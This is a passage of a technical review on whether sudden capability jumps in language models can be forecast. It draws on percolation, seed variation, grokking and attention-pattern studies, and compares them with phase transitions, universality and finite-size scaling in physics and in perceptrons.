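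The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its ability to match subjects, verbs and objects rose from almost nothing to perfect, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same point. It still chose suitable descriptive properties only slightly more than 10% of the time, which is about chance with ten classes. This score later rose to between 30 and 35%. Memorised pairs could account for 20% at most, so the model must have been inferring others. Its performance on scrambled sentences improved shortly after the jump at 1,000 steps, and again shortly after the descriptive score began to rise.

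If training adds links at a steady rate, the number of steps needed to reach the percolation threshold should be proportional to the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should take twice as many steps. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties, two measures of descriptive knowledge shifted as predicted, and the timing of grammar and verb learning didn't change. The threshold for unscrambling descriptive sentences also shifted, but four times as many properties took eight times as many steps, an exponent of 1.5 that they can't explain.

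In a single run, no one could have predicted from the flat descriptive score when it would start to rise. But someone who had trained models on a few smaller languages could have forecast the threshold for a larger one without examining any network, because the percolation model uses only the structure of the data. The forecaster would still need at least one run to fix the constant of proportionality, and for unscrambling would also have to measure the exponent. For ordinary text, the forecaster would also have to decide what the entities, properties and classes are, which is harder.

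Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that jump together, since they may share one underlying regularity that researchers can then test directly. Bhagia and colleagues saw such a jump in 2024, when accuracy rose on every benchmark at once as models learned to answer with letters.

### Models that differ only by chance

Developers usually train one model at each size, but for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models formed two groups, one that could do this and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose with size.

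The most common score therefore jumped at a particular size, while the average over all seeds rose more smoothly. Suppose, for example, that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 5%.

| Model size | Chance of success | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% | 30.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 81.5% |

A developer who trained one model per size would see a single lasting jump about 74% of the time, but the jump could come at size 2, 3 or 4. In most other cases, the score would fall at some point as size increased. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that scores jumped abruptly with size for models trained with one random seed and rose almost in a straight line for models trained with another, although the sizes and training data were the same.

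The two groups remained when the researchers switched from exact match to the loss on the worst token of each answer, so harsh scoring wasn't the cause. The networks also had a real capacity threshold. Successful models appeared suddenly at a depth of three layers, well below the depth at which success became the most common result. A developer who trained only one model per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size.

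Averaging doesn't smooth every jump. In another experiment, models had to turn statements into questions, and the researchers varied the share of training sentences that pointed to the correct grammatical rule. The average over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80% when that share reached 10%.

Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an existing language model, and then continued training it on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this because repeating the full training of a large model would have cost too much. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter version 80 times on each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some of these models scored near zero because they hadn't learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored at least about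 25% on the same mixture. This is weaker evidence about pretraining than the addition experiment, because most of each network was already trained.

A forecaster should predict both the probability of success at each model size and the score of a successful model. Estimating that probability takes many training runs, which cost far more than repeated answers from one model. If 20 small models all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of success is still about 14%. Aggregate loss may not help identify the successful runs. In the Qwen experiments, losses on MMLU formed separate groups, but the distribution of general training loss had a single smooth peak.

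### Learning where to look

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. There were ten models of each size, trained from different seeds. In one test, a model read a sequence of numbers, then most of the same sequence again, and had to supply the last number. All the 160- and 410-million-parameter models learned this by the end of training, but some smaller ones never did. The training step at which models learned it varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

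Within a run, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, typically 1,000 steps apart. Because the runs jumped at different times, their average could still rise smoothly.

The jumps coincided with changes in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses at each point. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards they concentrated on a few useful tokens, such as the previous one, which researchers call a sparse pattern. Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This closed most of the performance gap between the two checkpoints, which is good evidence that the earlier patterns had been limiting performance.

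The researchers then built artificial tasks whose patterns they knew. In one, each output bit depended on three of 16 earlier bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found another of these three-bit combinations. In a second task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps, but when the researchers steered its attention towards the right cells, it began learning after about 100 steps.

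Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn sooner because they have more heads, any of which may learn the right pattern. This helps explain why the odds improve with size, but it doesn't predict the outcome of an individual run. To identify the important heads and transplant their patterns, the researchers needed a model that had already made the jump. An outside observer could still fit how the share of successful seeds and the average learning time change with model size.

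The results may not carry over to benchmarks for large models. The largest network had 410 million parameters, the tasks were elementary, and most tests used a single prompt. The jump also came at different steps for different prompts on the same task, so the score on a test with many prompts could rise gradually even within one run.

### Progress that scores don't reveal

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave that name to a delay between memorising examples and learning the rule behind them. They trained small transformers on half of the table for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network had nearly memorised the training half within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Extrapolating the loss on the unseen half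 would have been even more misleading, because that loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network was doing while its scores stood still. Their network learned addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 50 = 37, from 30% of the possible pairs. By examining its parameters and activity, they found that it converts each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. It combines the angles of a and b, and calculates

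cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for each possible answer c. This equals 1 for the right answer. For any one value of k, some wrong answers get more than 0.998, but the network adds up the results for five values of k, and only the right answer does well on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues used this to define two measures of progress. For "restricted loss", they kept only the waves with these five frequencies in the network's output and measured the loss. For "excluded loss", they removed those waves and measured the loss on the training pairs. Excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the waves.

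| Passes through the training data | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | continues to fall | levels off |

For 8,000 passes, the ordinary losses on both training and unseen pairs stayed flat while the network was building the method it would later use. Of these experiments, this one is the strongest argument against predicting a jump without knowing the mechanism. More test questions or a smoother metric wouldn't have revealed the progress, because the researchers had already measured the loss, which is a smooth metric, on every unseen pair.

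Knowing the mechanism still didn't let Nanda and colleagues forecast the jump. They read the five frequencies off the finished network, so they could calculate the measures for earlier checkpoints only after the jump. They also say they have no general criterion for when the transition will come. Measures of this kind may not transfer between tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that one measure of the waves in a network tracks progress on modular addition well, but modular multiplication needs a different one.

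The sum of the squared parameters, a cruder measurement, also revealed some of the change. It fell smoothly during the flat period because training included weight decay, a constant pull towards smaller parameters. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking through the overall size of the parameters. A network with large parameters can fit the training data well, but it does well on new data only when their overall size is within a certain range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic. Measuring parameter size requires access to the network but no understanding of its algorithm.

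An observer with only the scores could also find a trend by comparing runs. Power and colleagues found that when a network trained on about 25 to 30% of a table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, a network trained on 25% would take roughly five to eight times as long as one trained on 30%. A forecaster could fit this trend to runs with more data and estimate when a run with less data would succeed. But the trend doesn't guarantee success. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no network generalised within the allotted training, even with 95% of the table.

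Grokking may also be a poor model for pretraining. Nanda and colleagues trained their network repeatedly on the same few thousand pairs. With enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, although both still fell sharply. In a 2024 version of their percolation study, Lubana and colleagues argue that explanations based on memorising a training set are unlikely to apply when a model rarely sees the same example twice. The attention experiments are closer to that situation because the training loss itself stalled and then dropped.

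### A similar order in different models

Skills may appear in a predictable order even if the timing of a jump is hard to predict. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from ten models on 91 tasks. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three of the tasks were simple, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form. The other 38 combined simple tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The researchers recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task and compared the resulting orders.

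The average rank correlation over all 45 pairs of models was 0.81, with values from 0.64 to 0.93. At 0.81, two tasks typically come in the same order in both models about four times in five. Copying came early in every model, followed by changes of letter case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multistep arithmetic was among the many harder tasks that followed.

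This result came entirely from scores, so an outside observer could use it. If a new model can already change word forms but can't translate, translation is a reasonable guess for what it will learn soon. The order doesn't show how much more training that will take, because timing varied between models. The tasks also ranged from copying a word to multi-step reasoning, so some similarity in their order across models is unsurprising. A consistent order among tasks of similar difficulty would be more useful for predicting which ability comes next.

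The agreement also depended on using a fixed accuracy threshold. When Liu, Sun and colleagues instead used the point where each model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They point out that a weak model can reach that fraction early without being good at the task.

In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than the simple tasks it was built from. In 19 it came before one of its parts, and in three, all of which involved finding the first letter of a word, it came before both. If the success rate on a combined task were always the product of the success rates on its parts, it could never pass 80% before they did. The exceptions suggest that models sometimes solve a combined task in another way, or that the test of the simple skill was harder than it looked.

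For the study's other main result, Liu, Sun and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity on each task over the prompts it answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves, so the researchers could estimate a combined task's curve from the curves of tasks whose averages were close to its own. On average, these estimates accounted for 68 to 84% of the variation in a task's accuracy over training, depending on the model. When the researchers based the estimates only on simple tasks, the typical error grew by 13.5 percentage points.

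This method reconstructs how a model learned a task, and it would be hard to use as an early warning. It needs correct answers to measure the internal activity, so the model must already be able to do the task at least occasionally. The researchers also left out tasks whose scores barely changed during training. Most of these involved reversing a word, and their scores stayed near zero. The estimates therefore don't test whether internal activity can reveal that a model is about to gain an ability it lacks.

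## What universality in physics predicts and what it leaves open

A phase transition is an abrupt change in a large system's state as one condition, the control parameter, varies smoothly. As temperature rises, for example, water boils and a magnet loses its magnetism. Physicists can predict a good deal about some of these changes without tracking individual atoms. Wei and colleagues used the phrase "phase transition" only to describe the shape of a curve, but the comparison suggests a way to forecast jumps in language models.

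### A model of a magnet

Pierre Curie noticed in 1895 that magnets lose their attraction above a certain temperature. According to Duminil-Copin (2022), in *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice*, this is about 770 °C for iron and slightly over 100 °C for some alloys. The Ising model, which Wilhelm Lenz proposed in 1920 and his student Ernst Ising developed, is the standard simple model of this change. It puts a "spin", which is either +1 or −1, on each site of a grid. The energy of an arrangement of spins is

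E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours and J is the coupling, the strength of the interaction between them. Neighbours that agree lower the energy. At temperature T, an arrangement with energy E occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), in units that make Boltzmann's constant 1. When T is low, arrangements with most spins aligned are by far the most probable. When T is high, energy matters less, and disordered arrangements dominate because there are so many more of them.

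The control parameter here is temperature. The order parameter, whose change marks the transition, is the magnetisation m, the average of all the spins. It is zero if +1 and −1 are equally common. The correlation length ξ is roughly the distance over which one spin's direction affects another's. *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (Wilson, 1982) explains that this distance grows as a magnet cools towards its critical temperature, Tc, and becomes infinite there.

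Ising solved the model only for a single chain of spins, which has no magnetism at any temperature above zero. Duminil-Copin recounts that Ising extrapolated from the chain and concluded that the model could not explain magnetism in two or three dimensions either. Rudolf Peierls later proved, in the same account, that it could, because the model has a phase transition in those dimensions that the chain lacks.

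### Critical exponents

Just below the critical temperature, the magnetisation follows a power law:

m ∝ (Tc − T)^β

The correlation length follows another, on both sides of Tc:

ξ ∝ |T − Tc|^(−ν)

β and ν are critical exponents. In the two-dimensional Ising model, β = 1/8 and ν = 1. The exact solution for a square grid shows how steep a change with β = 1/8 is.

| Distance below Tc | Magnetisation |
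|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0 |

Close to Tc, the magnetisation halves only when the remaining distance to Tc shrinks 256-fold. In real three-dimensional magnets, where β is about 1/3, it halves when the distance shrinks eightfold. These figures are for an infinite grid. In a finite grid, the correlation length can't grow much beyond the grid's width. Chan, Dłotko and colleagues (2026) note in *Topological signatures of criticality* that this rounds off the transition and shifts its apparent temperature.

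An older theory by Lev Landau gave β = 1/2 for all magnets. Wilson traces the error in this value to Landau's assumption that only fluctuations on the scale of atoms matter. Near Tc, patches of aligned spins occur at every size up to the correlation length, and a correct theory must include all of them.

### How repeated averaging removes detail

Wilson's method, the renormalisation group, deals with these sizes one at a time. It builds on an idea of Leo Kadanoff's, which *Fifty years of Wilsonian renormalization and counting* (2023) describes. The idea is to divide the grid into blocks and replace each block with a single spin that takes the majority value. With blocks of three by three sites, the new grid has a ninth as many spins, three times as far apart.

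The next step is to find which couplings between the block spins would produce the same large-scale behaviour as before. Kadanoff assumed that blocks interact only with their nearest neighbours, as the original spins do. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) points out that they can also interact in other ways, so a full calculation has to track many couplings. Physicists then shrink the picture so that the block spins are as close together as the original ones, and repeat the procedure.

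Each repetition divides the correlation length, counted in grid spacings, by three. Above Tc, the length eventually falls below one spacing, and the block spins look random. Below Tc, the blocks become more uniformly aligned at every step. At Tc, the correlation length is infinite and stays infinite when divided by three. The couplings then settle at values that further averaging doesn't change, called a fixed point.

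Near a fixed point, averaging over blocks b sites wide multiplies each small deviation by b^y, where y is a constant for that type of deviation. Deviations with positive y grow and are called "relevant", while those with negative y shrink and are called "irrelevant". In the two-dimensional Ising model, y = 1 for temperature, so with b = 3, a grid 0.1% away from Tc looks 0.3% away after one step and about 8% away after four. A microscopic detail with y = −2 shrinks ninefold at each step, to about 0.015% of its original size after four.

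The exponents follow from these growth rates. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature. One step divides ξ by b and multiplies t by b^y, so

ξ(t) = b · ξ(b^y · t)

A power law satisfies this equation only if ξ ∝ t^(−1/y), so ν = 1/y. With y = 1, ν = 1. Neither the value of J nor the arrangement of the grid appears in the result.

Three general features still affect the result:

- The number of dimensions. Wilson notes that Landau's theory becomes correct above four.
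- The symmetry of the order parameter. Reversing every spin in the Ising model leaves its energy unchanged. Magnets whose spins can point in any direction have a different symmetry and different exponents.
- The range of the interaction. If every spin interacts equally with every other, Landau's exponents are right.

Systems that agree on these features form a universality class and share critical exponents, even if they are physically very different. *Simplicial Lattice Study of the 2d Ising CFT* (2023) gives the example of water at its critical point, which has the same exponents as the three-dimensional Ising model. Wilson could therefore calculate exponents without data on any material. A simplified version of his method gives 0.6 for the exponent ν in three dimensions, compared with a measured value of about 2/3.

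### The case for forecasting without a mechanism

Suppose a jump in a language model's ability is a continuous phase transition, with model size or training data as the control parameter. If the model belongs to a universality class, how its score rises near the threshold depends on a few general features, not on the circuit that performs the task. A forecaster could then measure the exponents that describe this rise in small models and apply them to a large one. Physicists already do something similar with fluids, often knowing the molecular forces only roughly.

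Knowing an exponent can help locate a threshold. On a square grid with J = 1, the exact values of 1/ξ are 0.234 at T = 2.6 and 0.098 at T = 2.4, where the magnetisation is still zero. If ν = 1, then 1/ξ should fall to zero along a nearly straight line, and the line through these two points reaches zero at T = 2.256. The true critical temperature is 2.269. Landau's value, ν = 1/2, would give 2.358 from the same two points, an error about seven times as large.

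This method works only because the correlation length ξ changes well before the threshold. The magnetisation is zero at both temperatures, so it can't be used to predict the threshold, much like a benchmark score that stays at chance. To use the method on a language model, a forecaster would need to find a quantity that behaves like ξ.

The best evidence that a similar approach can work for AI concerns loss. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted how quickly loss falls as training data increases, using two properties of the text. The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them. They found a power law, n^(−c). A correlation is detectable only if it exceeds the sampling noise, which for P training tokens is about 1/√P, so the distance over which a model can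 use earlier text grows as P^(1/2c). The second property is how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text becomes available. Above its lowest possible value, this uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). Combining the two gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/2c)

| Text | γ | c | Predicted exponent, γ/2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
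| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

Models of two designs, trained from scratch, followed these predictions closely, even though Cagnetta and colleagues didn't adjust any constant in the formula to fit the models' learning curves. The calculation still relied partly on neural networks, because there are too many possible contexts to count directly. The researchers instead estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several designs gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

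One proposal is that many deep networks may form one universality class, with the same exponent on a given text but different prefactors, the constants that multiply the power law. These differences matter for forecasting because, with an exponent of 0.185, a model whose prefactor is 20% higher needs about 2.7 times as much data to reach the same excess loss. The experiments behind the proposal were small, with useful context of only a few tens of tokens. The law describes a smooth decline in loss, with no threshold.

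### The same exponents at different temperatures

A forecaster could identify the right universality class and still not know where the threshold is. In the two-dimensional Ising model, for example, the square, triangular and honeycomb lattices have the same critical exponents but very different critical temperatures.

| Grid | Neighbours per spin | β | ν | Tc/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1.519 |
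| Square | 4 | 1/8 | 1 | 2.269 |
| Triangular | 6 | 1/8 | 1 | 3.641 |

The renormalisation group explains this too. The exponents depend on behaviour near the fixed point, which all three grids share. The critical temperature, Tc, is the temperature at which averaging takes a grid's original couplings to that fixed point, so it depends partly on details that the averaging removes.

Joseph and Boettcher (2026), in *Exact critical-temperature bounds for two-dimensional Ising models*, call predicting the critical temperature of a given system "genuinely hard" for this reason. In their example, adding one spin in the middle of every link of the square grid lowers Tc/J from 2.269 to 1.308, and adding longer chains of spins can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. These changes leave the number of dimensions, the symmetry and the range of the interaction the same.

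A little structural information makes estimates of Tc much more accurate. Using the square grid's measured Tc as the estimate for the triangular grid gives a value 38% too low. Assuming instead that Tc is proportional to the number of neighbours gives 3.40, which is 7% too low. For the honeycomb grid, the same rule gives 1.70, which is 12% too high.

Joseph and Boettcher also prove an upper limit that requires just one fact about a grid, the largest number of neighbours, q, that any of its spins has:

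Tc/J ≤ 1/artanh(tan(π/2q))

The honeycomb, square and triangular grids reach this limit exactly. The other periodic grids in the comparison of 236 fall below it. Among those with q = 12, the highest critical temperature is only 66% of the limit. Counting neighbours therefore narrows the range of possible thresholds, but finding the actual one takes a full calculation or a measurement.

Thresholds in language models also appear to depend on details, since PaLM crossed some that larger models from other families had not. If such jumps belonged to a universality class, a forecaster could use one family's exponent for another, but would have to measure each family's threshold and multiplying constant separately. Near Tc on the square grid, for example, m is about 1.22 × (1 − T/Tc)^(1/8), and the constant 1.22 is specific to that grid.

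The power law also fails far from the threshold. At half the critical temperature, it gives a magnetisation of 1.12, but the true value is 0.998 and the maximum possible is 1. An exponent therefore can't be used to predict where a test score will level off.

### Boiling and other abrupt transitions

Universality of this kind applies to continuous transitions, in which the order parameter rises from zero without a jump. Boiling at ordinary pressure is a first-order transition, in which a property such as density jumps by a finite amount. Liquid water becomes only about 0.4% less dense between 95 and 100 °C, but its density falls about 1,600-fold when it turns to steam. Nobody could estimate the size or position of that drop by extending the liquid's density curve.

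The correlation length ξ stays finite in a first-order transition. After a few rounds of averaging, the blocks are larger than ξ, and the system moves away from any critical fixed point before its details have disappeared. The size of the jump and the heat it absorbs therefore differ between substances. When the transition happens can also depend on the system's history. Very clean water in a smooth container can remain liquid above 100 °C and then boil violently when disturbed.

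The same substance can undergo either kind of transition. As pressure rises, water's boiling point goes up and the densities of water and steam move closer together. At the critical point, at 218 atmospheres, the difference vanishes. Wilson describes drops and bubbles of every size mixing together there and turning the fluid milky by scattering light. Above that pressure, water does not boil. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, points out that raising the pressure on a liquid, heating it, and then lowering the pressure can turn it into a gas without any jump.

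This complicates the analogy with AI because developers usually change several other things when they make a larger model. A jump that appears when only model size increases might disappear if the training data also change.

It is also unclear whether a jump in ability would be a continuous or a discontinuous transition. The percolation model of Lubana and colleagues has a continuous one. The small networks that Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained to add numbers look more like water near its boiling point, which changes discontinuously. Networks of the same size either succeeded or mostly failed. But two groups of outcomes don't prove that a transition is discontinuous. A finite magnet below its critical temperature also has two, one with most spins up and one with most spins down, and its transition is continuous. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind to expect can't assume that there is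 a critical exponent to measure.

### What Anderson and the philosophers add

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) is the classic statement that large systems need laws of their own. The physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that anyone could predict what large collections of particles do from those laws alone. Physicists knew all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity, in which some cold metals lose all electrical resistance, for 30 years before they explained it.

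This argument suggests that even a complete account of a language model's parts might not be enough to predict what the model can do. Anderson also wrote that the behaviour of large aggregates can't be understood through "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles", which is a reason for caution when extrapolating from small models. But he doubted that lessons from physics carry over to very complex systems, writing that there "may well be no useful parallel" with biological and cultural ones.

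Philosophers of physics disagree about what the renormalisation group explains. Robert Batterman argues that explaining universality means showing why most details make no difference, and that even a full list of each system's microscopic causes wouldn't do this. He also thinks the explanation must treat the system as infinite, because only then is the transition perfectly sharp. Others, including Jeremy Butterfield, reply that large finite systems already show the behaviour that needs explaining, and that infinity is a useful approximation. Butterfield's position is more encouraging for a forecaster, because every neural network is finite.

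Batterman's account also makes the case for forecasting harder to support. Physicists show that details average out by applying the averaging to a formula for a system's energy. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how a language model acquires a skill, or knows what would correspond to a physical system's dimension or symmetry. AI researchers could still check empirically whether jumps in unrelated model families have the same shape, as physicists measured similar exponents in different materials before Wilson explained them.

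Even if they do, this would reveal little about the mechanism. McKenzie calls universality "both a blessing and a curse for theory", because very different microscopic accounts can fit the same large-scale observations equally well.

### Are sudden score gains emergence?

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reject the comparison with phase transitions, based on the evidence so far. They argue that in complexity science, a property is emergent when a few large-scale variables are enough to predict a system's behaviour without its microscopic details. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water behaves using quantities such as pressure instead of the positions of molecules. By this definition, emergence doesn't have to be abrupt, and a sudden gain in a test score isn't enough to establish it.

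They see three differences between jumps in language models and physical transitions. First, the jumps may result from the metric used, and it isn't clear that abilities have distinct phases. Second, temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" can mean a huge body of text, billions of interdependent parameters, or both. Third, a higher score doesn't show that the network has reorganised internally.

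The first objection fails in at least some cases, since researchers have found abrupt changes in loss as well as in accuracy. The second is weaker than it looks, because a magnet also has very many interacting parts, and a researcher can vary model size alone while keeping the data and training method fixed. Still, physicists can justify describing a magnet by its temperature because they have shown that most other details are irrelevant near Tc, and no one has shown the same for describing an AI model by its parameter count or compute.

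The third objection is correct about scores, but researchers have looked inside some networks. Nanda and colleagues, for example, found five waves that describe their grokking network far more simply than a list of its parameters would. Krakauer and colleagues themselves accept some such evidence, including a study of an image-recognition network whose internal encoding changed in character as its performance improved.

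Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, go further towards a description with a few large-scale variables. They summarise how a model represents a document at each layer by measuring how distinct the document is from others and how many independent directions its tokens vary along. In eight trained models from five families, both numbers settled in the same small region. In most of 156 networks with random parameters, they drifted away from it.

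Song and colleagues then followed one model, Pythia-1.4B, through training. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of its deeper-layer states inside the region jumped from almost zero to a large majority, which they interpret as a phase transition. But the jump came within the first 0.4% of training, and they didn't connect it to any particular skill. They also had to record the network's internal activity, so the result partly answers Krakauer and colleagues, but an outside observer without that access couldn't use the method.

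Part of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means. McKenzie calls a property emergent if the whole system has it and its parts don't. Arithmetic in a language model would qualify, because no single parameter can add. Abruptness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence on this definition either. Whether an ability counts as emergent has no bearing on whether someone could have forecast it.

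The same paper contains a stronger objection to forecasting from universality. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish systems whose complex behaviour comes from many simple, nearly identical parts, such as magnets, from systems that absorb complexity from their surroundings, such as brains and language models. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually. Krakauer and colleagues compare a sudden gain in ability to a computer program that works only once its last piece is in place. If skills develop like that, each jump depends on which piece was missing, and there is no reason to expect different skills to share an exponent.

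## Using small systems to locate a threshold in large ones

Physicists often locate a phase transition by simulating systems far smaller than the one they want to know about. A piece of iron contains more than 10^20 atoms, while a simulated magnet may have a few hundred spins. They extrapolate from the small systems to the large one using finite-size scaling, the closest equivalent in physics to forecasting a large model's threshold from small models. Researchers have applied this method to neural networks since the 1990s, and in one well-studied case it gave a precise but wrong answer.

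### How size rounds and shifts a transition

The average magnetisation of an Ising grid is taken over all arrangements of its spins, each weighted by e^(−E/T), where E is the arrangement's energy and T is the temperature. Physicists ignore the sign of the magnetisation here, because otherwise every arrangement would cancel with the one that has every spin flipped. A grid of 10 by 10 spins has 2^100 arrangements. Each weight changes smoothly with temperature, and so does any finite sum of them, so the magnetisation can't have a kink, and only an infinite grid has a sharp transition.

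A finite grid also shifts the transition. As a grid cools towards Tc, its correlation length ξ grows. Once ξ reaches the grid's width L, most of the spins line up, even though the temperature is still above Tc. What matters is therefore the ratio L/ξ. Since ξ ∝ |T − Tc|^(−ν), this ratio depends only on the combination (T − Tc)L^(1/ν), and the magnetisation near Tc follows

m = L^(−β/ν) f((T − Tc) L^(1/ν))

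where the function f is the same for every size. If someone plots m·L^(β/ν) against (T − Tc)L^(1/ν), the curves for all grids should fall on top of each other, which physicists call a scaling collapse. For a very large grid, the formula has to reproduce the ordinary power law, m ∝ (Tc − T)^β. It does so if f grows as the power β of its argument, because the factors of L then cancel.

The apparent transition, for example the temperature at which the magnetisation fluctuates most, comes at a fixed value of f's argument. Its temperature is therefore

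T(L) = Tc + a/L^(1/ν)

where a is a constant. Suppose that the apparent transition is at 2.519 on a grid 10 spins wide and at 2.394 on a grid 20 spins wide. If ν = 1, doubling the width halves the distance to Tc. The remaining distance must then equal the 0.125 by which the temperature has just fallen, so Tc = 2.269, which is correct for the square grid. A forecaster who used ν = 0.63, the exponent of the three-dimensional model, would assume that doubling the width cuts the distance to a third, and would get about 2.33. Universality thus helps to locate a threshold, but only if the forecaster knows the universality class.

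With a third grid, the forecaster can estimate the exponent instead of assuming it. On a grid 40 spins wide, the apparent transition would be at about 2.332 if ν = 1 and at about 2.352 if ν = 0.63. But estimating the exponent magnifies measurement errors. If the third measurement is off by 0.005, the estimate of Tc will be off by about 0.02.

### Finding the point where curves cross

The physicist Kurt Binder found a way to locate Tc without knowing any exponent. It uses a quantity now called the Binder cumulant, which *Frustrated quantum Ising spins simulated by spinless bosons in a tilted lattice* (2012) defines as

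U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets stand for averages over many samples of the same grid. Far below Tc, m is always close to +m₀ or −m₀, so ⟨m⁴⟩ equals ⟨m²⟩² and U is 2/3. Far above Tc, m follows a bell curve around zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ is three times ⟨m²⟩², so U is 0. The factors L^(−β/ν) in the scaling formula cancel in the ratio of ⟨m⁴⟩ to ⟨m²⟩², so U depends only on (T − Tc)L^(1/ν), which is zero at Tc for every grid size. Plots of U against temperature for grids of different sizes therefore cross at Tc.

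Crossings also converge faster than ordinary apparent transitions, as *Monte Carlo simulation of O(2) phi^4 field theory in three dimensions* explains. With the correction exponent that *Quantum criticality with two length scales* (2016) gives for the two-dimensional Ising model, doubling the grid's width cuts the error in the crossing point by a factor of nearly seven, compared with two for the apparent transition. Finite-size scaling can be very accurate under good conditions. In *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011), a scaling collapse of the same model gave Tc = 2.26921 ± 0.00002 and ν = 0.9985 ± 0.0011, against exact values of 2.26919 and 1. In many other systems the crossings drift as the grids get larger, so physicists have to extrapolate them too.

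The method requires small systems on both sides of the threshold. With a magnet, a physicist can set even a 10-by-10 grid to any temperature. A forecaster could do the same with AI only if they could also move a small model across the threshold by changing something other than its size.

### A neural network with a known threshold

The perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, meets this condition. It multiplies N inputs by N weights, adds the results and outputs only the sign of the total. Suppose it has to give a randomly chosen sign for each of p random input patterns. The size is N, and the control parameter is α = p/N, the number of patterns per weight. If the weights can take any value, the probability that some set of weights gets every pattern right has an exact formula:

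P = 2^(1−p) × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, N−1)]

where C(p−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from p − 1. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Patterns per weight | 10 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 85% | 99.9% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.5% |

The curves for all sizes cross at exactly two patterns per weight, and the transition gets sharper as the network grows. Nadler and Fink (1997) showed in *Finite size scaling in neural networks* that these curves collapse onto one another with ν = 2. No such formula exists for perceptrons whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so they tried every combination of weights in networks with up to 30 inputs, using about 1,000 random sets of patterns for each data point. These curves also crossed, and they collapsed neatly with ν of about 1.7, which put the threshold at 0.796 ± 0.010 patterns per weight.

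In 1989, Krauth and Mézard calculated a threshold of 0.833 using a method from the physics of disordered magnets. Nadler and Fink took the discrepancy as a sign that this calculation was inadequate. Schröder and Urbanczik, in *Comment on "Finite Size Scaling in Neural Networks"*, replied that the networks were too small. Beyond the threshold, the probability of success must fall as networks grow, but at 0.810 patterns per weight it rose slightly, from 66.6% with 21 inputs to 67.0% with 42. That rise is less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence by itself. But they also found that at 0.8 patterns per weight the probability changed direction as the networks grew, which the scaling formula doesn't allow.

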